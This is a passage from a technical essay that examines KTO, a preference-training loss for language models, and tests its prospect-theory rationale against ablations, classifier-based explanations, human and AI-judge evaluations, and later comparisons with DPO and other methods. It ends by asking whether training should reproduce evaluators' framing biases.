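| | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A sum of money that the person sees | A log-ratio of two models' probabilities, which no evaluator sees |
| Reference point | Often the status quo | An average over mismatched outputs in the training batch |
| Value curve | A power function with no upper limit | A logistic function between 0 and 1 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | One weight for each label, both 1 by default |
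| Probability weights | Unlikely extremes count for more | None |

KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity on both sides of it, but drops the measured parameter values. With both weights at 1, it has no loss aversion, so a move of 20 nats above the reference point raises the value by as much as a move of 20 nats below the reference point lowers it.

Other researchers nonetheless describe the method as if loss aversion were built in. Raheja and Pochhi call KTO's losses asymmetric, "reflecting loss aversion". Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods, then tested how easily a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected outputs using the models' internal activations. KTO made this easiest, which they attribute to a loss-aversion parameter above 1. That explanation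 requires a non-default setting, and supporting it would require comparing KTO models trained with different weights. A simpler explanation is that KTO trains the model to put desirable outputs on one side of a threshold and undesirable ones on the other, which would make them easier to separate.

### Human-aware losses against the others

The main evidence for human-aware losses as a family is a comparison of four methods. DPO and the offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 and −1 count as human-aware losses, while conditional fine-tuning and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) do not. SLiC pushes the chosen output's probability above the rejected one's until the gap reaches a set margin, and adds an ordinary language-modelling term. Ethayarajh and colleagues used each method to train four Pythia and three Llama models, ranging from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4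 to compare each model's answers with the ones that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

The human-aware losses matched or beat the other two at every size, but after correction for multiple comparisons the gap was significant only for the two largest models, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. Only these two models reached a 50% win rate, and only with human-aware losses. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone. Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did much worse, and it was sensitive to its settings.

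The comparison has two methods on each side, so it can't show which of their many differences mattered. One candidate is the reference model, since only the human-aware methods measure every output against one. A developer could value a reference model just because it keeps the policy from drifting into bad text, which was its purpose in RLHF before researchers brought in prospect theory.

Later work also makes it doubtful that human-awareness itself predicts success. SimPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, has no reference model, so it does not count as human-aware, for the same reason as conditional fine-tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025), SimPO, DPO and a length-normalised DPO performed similarly when each used its best settings.

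### Taking KTO apart

A more direct test is to change one part of KTO at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this by training Zephyr, a chat model derived from Mistral-7B, for one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks), TydiQA (questions in many languages) and AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers.

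| Version | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

All three changes lowered the scores on GSM8K and BBH, which is the best evidence that the particular design matters. But they support rather different conclusions about the psychology.

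Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and made almost no difference to the AI judge's results. The drop on GSM8K may be due to chance. All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of half a point, as they would be if the test used 200 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

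The concave version replaces $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, the curve in DPO. It scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BBH. Prospect theory says that people's value curve is convex for losses, as $\sigma$ is, so on this point the version closer to human psychology did better. But $\log\sigma$ is also loss-averse, unlike $\sigma$, and counts a loss up to two and a half times as much as a gain over the range worked out earlier for DPO. The same experiment supports diminishing sensitivity to losses and counts against loss aversion.

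The linear version's BBH score collapsed to 6.1 for a mechanical reason. When the value function is a straight line, the loss for a rejected output keeps falling as the output becomes less probable, without ever levelling off. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making rejected text less and less likely, however much this damages the rest of the model. Any value function that flattens out removes this incentive, whether or not it resembles a human one.

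The amount of curvature seems to matter less than having some. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 means that an output has to move about 176 nats from the reference point, instead of 18, before its weight in the gradient halves. With that change, the GSM8K score went from 53.5 to 54.0 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 49.8. Ethayarajh and colleagues call $\beta$ the degree of risk aversion, but the values they recommend for UltraFeedback run from 0.05 for one version of Llama-3 8B to 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The labels and evaluators are the same for both, so a parameter that described the evaluators ought not to differ tenfold between the two models. If a nat means something different in each model and $\beta$ converts the units, then $\beta$ isn't measuring risk aversion alone.

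The tests are also mismatched with the theory. If KTO does better because it gives people what they value, we would expect the gain mainly in what people approve of. But replacing DPO with KTO added 13.5 points on GSM8K, which is scored on whether a number is right. On TydiQA, KTO scored 5 points below the model it started from. An AI model rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the evaluator whose perception the loss might have matched wasn't a person. Human judges did prefer KTO's outputs to DPO's in a separate evaluation, but it didn't include altered versions of KTO, so it can't show which part of the loss they were responding to.

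### How loss-averse is the best loss, and how loss-averse are people?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied $\lambda_D$, the weight on desirable outputs, while keeping the weight on undesirable outputs at 1. Setting $\lambda_D$ below 1 makes undesirable outputs count for more than desirable ones, which is the closest equivalent to loss aversion in KTO.

| $\lambda_D$ | Undesirable weight relative to desirable | GSM8K | BBH |
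|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights were best on both tests, and the setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 was by far the worst on BBH. On HumanEval, a code-writing benchmark, the best of the five settings was 1.33.

When a dataset has unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing weights that give the desirable ones 1 to 1.5 times the total influence of the undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, that means a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15. On a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of desirable examples worked best, whichever kind was scarcer, while on UltraFeedback an even balance worked best. The best settings therefore weighted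 gains at least as heavily as losses, whereas loss aversion would weight losses more heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones, and that a task such as preventing toxic language may need the opposite weights. This is sensible, but it bases the weights on the task rather than on how evaluators feel about losses.

Researchers also haven't settled how loss-averse people are. The 2.25 figure comes from 25 students. A 2024 meta-analysis by the economist Alexander Brown and colleagues covered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart combined a narrower set of experiments, on gambles that mix gains with losses, and found an average of only 1.31, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.53. In the table, KTO's second setting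 happens to be close to 1.96 and its first close to 1.31. Neither did better than equal weights on GSM8K or BBH.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains. Much of that evidence comes from people demanding more to give up a mug than others will pay for one, or sticking with whatever they already have. Gal and Rucker pointed out that inertia would produce the same behaviour, because keeping the mug and keeping one's money are both ways of doing nothing. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz replied that loss aversion exists but depends on the circumstances. In 2020, Kellen Mrkva and colleagues reported, from samples totalling 17,720 people, that loss aversion is real but weaker among people who know the subject well.

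If that last finding carries over to text, a doctor and a casual user judging the same medical answers would need different weights. But these studies concern money and consumer goods, so even the higher average gives little guidance about how much more a misleading answer about rice bothers people than a helpful one pleases them.

### KTO as a classifier

The rival explanation doesn't rely on the evaluator's psychology. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to predict whether an output gets a thumbs-up, using the policy's own implied reward as the score. The classifier's probability of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r - \delta)$, where $r$ is the implied reward including the factor $\beta$, and $\delta$ is a baseline that sets the dividing line between the two labels. KTO with equal weights trains exactly this classifier, and its loss for each example is the probability that the classifier gives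 to the wrong label. In the earlier example, where the value of output A was 0.574, the classifier gives a thumbs-up a probability of 0.574, and the loss is the remaining 0.426, which is the probability it gives to a thumbs-down.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why training such a classifier should produce a good policy. They use the standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. For a chosen output with reward $r_w$ and a rejected one with reward $r_l$, they prove that

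$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta)\; -\log\sigma(\delta - r_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classifier's. To see why this holds, write $a = r_w - \delta$ and $b = \delta - r_l$. The right side is then the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

The first two terms on their own give the DPO loss, and the other two are always positive. A low classifier loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, even though the classifier is never trained on two answers side by side.

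The inequality also gives a reason to use the baseline $\delta$. Suppose $r_w$ is 1 and $r_l$ is −1. The DPO loss is 0.13, and with $\delta = 0$ the classifier's loss is 0.63. If training raises both rewards by 3, the DPO loss doesn't change, but the classifier's loss rises to 2.15 because the rejected output is now classified as good. Moving $\delta$ to 3 brings the loss back to 0.63. Jung and colleagues prove that the extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards. In training, they use a running estimate of the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down outputs. KTO's reference point has a similar effect when the policy drifts, and this explanation doesn't assume that annotators have a reference point in mind.

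The theorem does not cover KTO itself. With weights of 1, KTO's loss for a pair cannot exceed 2, while the DPO loss has no upper limit, so KTO's loss cannot be an upper bound on DPO's. The theorem does show that labels on single outputs can replace comparisons without any theory of how people perceive value.

Jung and colleagues tested the idea with two models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, and used GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic's HH data, KTO improved the win rate over the starting model by about half as much as DPO. The plain classifier also did worse than DPO, but adding the baseline improved it with both models on both datasets, and it then beat DPO in two of the four cases.

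They then imitated real user feedback, where thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels often come from different kinds of prompt. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code. Their full method gives more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up set. It beat the unweighted classifier on all three datasets with both models, while KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three. However, every method used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which may have been too low for KTO.

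Taking the logarithm of $\sigma$ gives the concave version of KTO, which is a cross-entropy classifier with KTO's own reference point. It did much worse than standard KTO on GSM8K and BBH. The classifier explanation must therefore add that the loss's gradient should shrink on examples the model gets badly wrong. As the symmetry argument for noisy labels showed, this helps when data are mislabelled, whether the labels come from people, programs or other language models. Opinions differ on whether it is always an advantage. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, favours cross-entropy because it "preserves informative gradients across samples".

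Classifier-like losses have also come from other starting points. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) includes noise contrastive alignment, which likewise builds its loss from a separate logistic term for each output. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) start from the formula for the best RLHF policy. They calculate what each output's log-ratio should be, given its score and the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and penalise the squared error. They report that this beats KTO on automatic metrics and with AI judges. However, their method learns from UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO can use only a good or bad label, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information.

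### Same code, different losses

Comparing results across papers does not isolate the effect of the loss, because laboratories also differ in other ways. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, avoided this problem by running many methods in the same code on Qwen 2.5 models. The models generated their own preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems. Over five runs per method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, KTO averaged 50.5% on the test problems and DPO averaged 49.8% (p = 0.62). In a set of 20 losses, none of the alternatives significantly outperformed DPO after correction for multiple tests.

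This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because the runs varied so much that the true difference between KTO and DPO could be anywhere from about 2.5 points in DPO's favour to 4 in KTO's. One loss scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was not significant in the corrected test. But an advantage as large as KTO's 13.5 points with Zephyr would have been easy to detect. Li also used the same learning rate for every method and the published defaults for the other settings, which again may not have suited KTO.

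The ranking of the methods changed with model size. SimPO was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and KTO at 80.2%. If a loss succeeded by matching the evaluator, there would be no obvious reason for the ranking to change when the model grows and the evaluator stays the same.

Li's results also suggest that some large gains on GSM8K could come from learning the answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the required format, but 62.9% when the grader accepted it in any form. A loss that teaches formatting can therefore raise the score without improving the model's mathematics. There is no sign that this explains KTO's result with Zephyr, but it would be easy to check. Gains in mathematics are also not unique to KTO. *Insights into Alignment* (2025), which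 tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks, found that alignment methods generally improve mathematical problem-solving but do little for complex reasoning.

KTO's advantage disappears on open-ended conversation in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Its average scores on MT-Bench, a test scored by an AI judge, were 4.70, 6.31 and 7.28 for the three models. DPO's were 4.70, 6.45 and 7.39, and the original models' were 4.84, 6.33 and 7.35. Neither method changed the scores much, so they provide little evidence about why KTO works when it does.

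The looser reading is more plausible on present evidence. A flattening curve helps in some settings and a baseline probably helps, but both benefits can be explained in ways that apply to any source of labels. The literal reading hasn't been refuted, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have measured how a group of annotators value gains and losses in text and then used those measurements to train models.

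One could start with text whose quality is easy to count, such as travel plans with a known number of mistakes. Each annotator holds a plan with four mistakes and may exchange it for a coin toss. Tails gives a plan with six. The experimenter varies the number of mistakes in the plan for heads until the annotator is willing to toss. Someone who feels gains and losses equally will accept once heads removes two mistakes, while someone with a loss aversion of 2 will hold out until it removes all four. (This ignores curvature, which further questions with larger and smaller stakes could estimate.)

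The most and least loss-averse annotators then label the same outputs, and a program also labels them by counting mistakes. The experimenter selects examples so that the three sets of labels have equal shares of thumbs-up and similar error rates. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from label balance or noise, which the classifier explanation already predicts will matter.

The experimenter trains the same starting model on each set, using several ratios of $\lambda_U$ to $\lambda_D$ and several value curves. The curves should include cross-entropy and at least one that flattens like KTO's but has no connection with prospect theory. Each loss gets its own learning rate and enough runs to detect a difference of two or three points.

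In the final test, new members of both groups see ten answers from each of two trained models and choose which model to keep. They need to see several answers from each model because loss aversion concerns how people weigh the chance of a good answer against the risk of a bad one.

If the literal reading is right, the loss-averse group should prefer models trained with a heavier weight on undesirable outputs, the other group should not, and the best ratio of weights should follow the degree of loss aversion measured with the coin tosses. If KTO is simply a good classifier, the same settings should work best for both groups and for the program's labels, and the best settings should change when the experimenter adds wrong labels or uses a different starting model.

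## Do people prefer the outputs?

A developer can use KTO without knowing why it works, as long as people like what the trained model writes. Researchers have checked whether people do by asking people or another language model to judge the outputs, and by giving the trained model tasks with known answers. For the rice question, a person or GPT-4 could choose between two answers, and a benchmark could test whether the answer mentions the fridge. Only human judgments measure preference directly, but most of the evidence about KTO comes from model judgments and benchmarks, which are cheaper.

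### What the human judges chose

Ethayarajh and colleagues drew 256 prompts at random from the test set of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Each prompt was a conversation ending with a user message. Two versions of Mistral-7B, one trained with KTO and one with DPO, each wrote the next reply. Workers at an annotation company compared each reply with the dataset's own answer and picked the one more appropriate for an assistant. The study skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons per method.

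| Win rate over the dataset's answers (%), with 90% interval | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 62.1 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 60.0 ± 3.7 |

Human judges preferred KTO's replies 156 times and DPO's 133 times. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and is the most direct evidence that people like KTO's effect on a language model's replies.

However, nobody compared KTO's replies directly with DPO's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their win rates against the dataset's answers imply that KTO would win about 62% of direct comparisons, but other outcomes are possible. For example, if DPO's reply were useless on 30% of prompts and slightly better than KTO's on the other 70%, DPO would win 70% of direct comparisons but could still have the lower win rate against the dataset's answers.

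The study also covers only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. It reports no repeated judgments, so we can't tell how many of the 428 choices people would make again a month later. It leaves out expert questions, where fluent mistakes are hardest to notice.

### GPT-4 as a substitute for people

GPT-4 also favoured KTO, but by only 5.2 points, which was not significant. KTO's lead was 5.6 points larger with human judges, but the standard error of that difference is about as large. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and may not need the explanation that Ethayarajh and colleagues draw from their theorem about comparisons.

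GPT-4 agreed with 68.7% of the individual human judgments for KTO's replies and 65.9% for DPO's. This is modestly higher than the agreement expected from two judges with the same win rates choosing independently, which is about 57% for KTO and 52% for DPO. The paper presents the result as validation of GPT-4 as a judge. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4 had to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, while the workers had to pick the more appropriate reply.

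An AI judge's mistakes may favour one training method, and using more prompts would not average out this bias as it would random disagreement. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives a reason to expect such bias. Two people rated 200 items in each domain, and the researchers measured how closely an AI judge's preferences followed theirs. The correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.57 for a model with only supervised fine-tuning, 0.61 for DPO, 0.66 for PPO and 0.68 for the paper's proposed method. The AI judges sometimes rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims that people marked down, particularly claims about obscure subjects. If one method produces more of these claims than another, an AI judge will overrate it.

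### AI-judged results from 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on the seven Pythia and Llama models from their comparison of human-aware losses, again with GPT-4 as the judge. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models, and they suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before KTO and DPO perform differently.

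The paper's summary, that KTO matches or exceeds DPO from 1 to 30 billion parameters, therefore combines a rough tie when models first go through supervised fine-tuning, as is usual, with a KTO lead when they skip it. Without that stage, the DPO models rambled and invented entire conversations, while the KTO models kept answers at about their original length. A judge that values conciseness will penalise rambling heavily, so KTO's lead mostly shows that it works better without supervised fine-tuning. That is useful, since the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with both stages, but it doesn't show that KTO produces better answers when both methods follow supervised fine-tuning.

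The same failure can occur after fine-tuning. In one example, a user asks the 30-billion-parameter model for shows like *Breaking Bad*. The KTO version recommends *Narcos*, *Sons of Anarchy* and *Better Call Saul*. The DPO version answers and then writes several more messages for both the user and the assistant.

GPT-4 was also the judge in the tests where KTO scored higher than DPO despite missing data. When KTO was trained on one output per prompt, its win rate for Mistral-7B fell from 65.2% to 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 62.1% for the official instruction-tuned Mistral. The 90% intervals extend three to four points either side of each rate, so the results support the claim that KTO does about as well as DPO with far less data, but not that it does better.

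### Benchmark scores

KTO's largest benchmark gain over DPO was on GSM8K with Zephyr, and most of that gain remained when KTO used only one output per prompt.

| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one output per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
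| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge) | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's average is 3.8 points higher than DPO's, almost entirely because of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Its higher score on AlpacaEval 2 roughly offsets its lower score on TydiQA. The TydiQA gap disappears when KTO trains on only one output per prompt, so it probably isn't inherent to the objective.

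A better mathematics score doesn't mean people like the answers more. In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with KTO on desirable examples only and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The KTO model scored 12.5 on GSM8K and the fine-tuned model scored 1.0, but the fine-tuned model did better with the AI judge, winning 7.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons while the KTO model won 5.5%.

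### When other groups compare the methods

KTO has no consistent lead in comparisons by other researchers, many of which use benchmarks or AI judges. Li trained models with KTO and DPO in shared code, using only GSM8K problems. The two objectives gave similar GSM8K scores at 1.5 billion parameters, and DPO led at 7 billion. Li also tested the smaller models on other tasks, where the choice of objective made almost no difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, KTO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. On three tests of general reasoning, the averages were 59.4% for KTO, 59.2% for DPO and 59.3% for the model before training.

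Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of AI-judged comparisons in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. Their dataset, ArabPref, contains pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours for each of the 22 Arab League countries, on matters such as business dress and public affection. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ArabPref, on the Arabic part of CARE, an existing preference dataset, or on both. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy. The table gives the average score for DPO, then KTO.

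| Model and language | ArabPref | CARE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 3.78 / 3.89 | 3.92 / 3.72 | 3.91 / 3.89 |
| Llama, Arabic | 3.59 / 3.42 | 3.30 / 3.19 | 3.69 / 3.35 |
| Qwen, English | 4.41 / 4.55 | 4.30 / 4.16 | 4.18 / 4.14 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 4.02 / 4.38 | 4.11 / 4.07 | 4.25 / 4.47 |
| Jais, English | 4.53 / 3.69 | 4.18 / 3.64 | 4.60 / 3.86 |
| Jais, Arabic | 4.31 / 3.77 | 3.71 / 3.58 | 4.34 / 3.92 |

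DPO scored higher than KTO in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The four where KTO scored higher all used Llama or Qwen, and three of them involved training on ArabPref alone. Supervised fine-tuning on both datasets gave all three models their best English averages, so imitating good answers worked better in English than DPO or KTO.

Liang and colleagues also asked people to score answers, and the human scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with GPT-4o's. That supports using GPT-4o as a rough guide, but it doesn't show which method's answers people preferred.

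The AI judge and the benchmark sometimes ranked the methods differently. For Qwen trained on ArabPref, GPT-4o gave KTO higher scores in both languages, but DPO did slightly better in both on 992 multiple-choice questions about appropriate behaviour, with 67.0% against 66.4% in English and 58.0% against 57.5% in Arabic. Those gaps are well within chance, but they give no sign that the model with the better-rated answers knew more about local customs.

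Papers that introduce a new method often compare it with KTO, and KTO often does worse. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its objective outperformed KTO and SimPO on Anthropic's HH data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* reports gains over KTO and DPO from labelling each function in a program separately. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so these results are weak evidence against KTO, just as the original KTO paper is weak evidence against DPO.

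### Was the tuning equal?

In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method unless stated otherwise. They say this made the comparison fair, but the rate is well below the one they recommend for KTO. If their advice holds for Mistral-7B, the human study used a poor setting for KTO and may understate its advantage. But they took most of DPO's settings from the original DPO paper, so these may not be the best ones for their models and data either.

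Later studies have continued to use equal settings. Li trained every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, twice the DPO default that Ethayarajh and colleagues cite for 8-billion-parameter models and a fifth of the rate they recommend for KTO. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for both methods, with a $\beta$ of 0.2 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) kept its general training settings from DPO and adjusted only those specific to each method, such as KTO's two label weights. All the methods worked, and some did better than DPO. By contrast, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* gave KTO twice DPO's learning rate.

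A learning rate too low for KTO could explain part of the Jais result. Training on ArabPref with DPO raised that model's English average from 3.74 to 4.53, but training with KTO left it almost unchanged at 3.69, as if KTO had hardly trained the model. Underfitting, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge as a risk of KTO, would produce a similar result.

KTO also has more settings to choose than DPO, which has only $\beta$. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts three for KTO: $\beta$ and the weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. A researcher who searches over all three has more chances to find a combination that does well on the test by chance, while one who keeps the defaults may underestimate KTO. A fairer design would give each method the same number of trial runs and choose its settings on separate data before asking people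 to judge the outputs.

### Human judges and generated images

Human evaluation is easier with images, because a judge can take in two pictures at a glance. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of the finished image depends on every possible path through those steps, which is impractical to compute. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, therefore applies the value function to one step at a time:

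$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[U\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy image at step $t$, $x_0$ is the finished image, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference point. The factor $w(x_0)$ is 1 for a desirable image and −1 for an undesirable one. Li and colleagues tried several shapes for the value function $U$, and the logistic curve from KTO worked best.

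The training data came from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of paired preferences. An image counted as desirable if it had been preferred at least once, even if it lost nine comparisons and won only one. This rule gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images.

In the user study, judges saw two images for the same prompt, one from Diffusion-KTO and one from another model, and said which they preferred. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model, to a version with supervised fine-tuning, and to Diffusion-DPO, the equivalent adaptation of DPO. The text study lacks this direct comparison. However, Li and colleagues used the officially released Diffusion-DPO model rather than training one under matched conditions, so the two models' training may have differed in more than the objective.

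The size of the lead is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compared the same two models with five automated scorers. Diffusion-KTO's win rate over Diffusion-DPO was 78.4% with ImageReward, 74.2% with a classifier of aesthetic quality and 61.8% with PickScore, but only 53.2% with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and 51.6% with HPS v2. The results from ImageReward and HPS v2 differ this much even though both are trained to predict which images people prefer.

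### Where researchers use KTO

Recent work uses KTO mainly where comparisons are hard to get. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied it at LinkedIn to a language model that refines a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it token by token. The probability of such a model's output is hard to calculate, so they used a lower bound. For the reference point, they used the batch's average implied reward instead of KTO's mismatched pairs. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another.

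*MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) includes KTO among methods for translating manuscripts in Vietnam's old character-based script. It recommends KTO when bad examples are noisy, scarce or only partly paired with good ones.

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used doctors' original replies as the undesirable examples and versions that the researchers had modified to be more soothing as the desirable ones. The labels therefore reflect a decision about what patients should prefer, and training makes the model less likely to write what the doctors wrote. An evaluation that rewards the same soothing style would show that KTO had followed the labels, but finding out whether patients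 wanted the change would require asking them.

### A win rate depends on how people are asked

Using human judges doesn't entirely solve this problem, because their judgments can depend on how they are collected. The human study used comparisons, even though the theoretical case for KTO relies on the limits of comparisons. We therefore can't tell from the 72.9% win rate whether the workers liked KTO's replies or just disliked them less than OpenAssistant's.

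Asking the workers to approve or reject each reply on its own would settle that, but it might change which method does better. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people rated the answers instead of comparing them. Checking an AI judge against human comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any preference that exists only when people see two answers side by side.

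A ranking of models can still be stable when individual judgments are not. In *FestDPO* (2026), 15 people rated images from four models for 80 prompts, without knowing which model made each image. Their ratings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 for prompt match and 0.32 for aesthetics, but all 15 gave the same model the highest average on both. Averaging over many images removed the idiosyncrasies of single ratings, but it couldn't remove any taste shared by all the raters, who were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers.

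For KTO, the equivalent test would have people compare one set of its replies directly with DPO's, rate each reply separately, and repeat both tasks some weeks later. Ethayarajh and colleagues also call for evaluation in real use, where people bring their own questions and have a stake in the answers. Feedback from real use has its own biases, since a user who reheats rice after reading a reassuring answer may click thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was safe. But these biases differ from those of a paid comparison, so a lead that held up in both settings would be harder to dismiss as a product of the procedure.

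## Should a training target reproduce the evaluator's biases?

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how dangerous an operation is. The chatbot can answer that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. People react differently to these two wordings of the same fact, so suppose that most annotators give the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. A developer who accepts prospect theory could use it in two opposite ways. They could estimate how much of the approval comes from the wording and remove that part, to infer what people want from the answer. Or they could train the model to produce whatever people perceive as most valuable, which makes the effect of the wording part of the target. KTO takes the second approach, with the stated aim of maximising the utility of outputs.

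### Value as people perceive it

The argument for maximising perceived value depends on the premises that training should make a model useful to people, that an output is as useful as they perceive it to be, and that prospect theory describes how they perceive that usefulness.

Almost everyone agrees that a model should be useful, but that doesn't settle whom it should be useful to. The annotator who labels the answer about the operation isn't the person having the operation. Users can also value something that harms other people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up the answers may measure users' enjoyment well, but it leaves out the copyright holders' interests.

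The idea that usefulness is whatever people perceive is harder to accept. Training on the thumbs-up makes the survival wording more probable, while the patient's risk of dying stays at 10%. Some of the extra approval may reflect a real benefit, since a patient who has already decided to have the operation may worry less after reading the gentler answer. But if a patient would agree to the operation after one wording and refuse it after the other, its perceived value depends on the wording and can't settle which decision is better. Training would also favour an answer that calls the operation safe and gives no figure, if annotators found that even more comforting.

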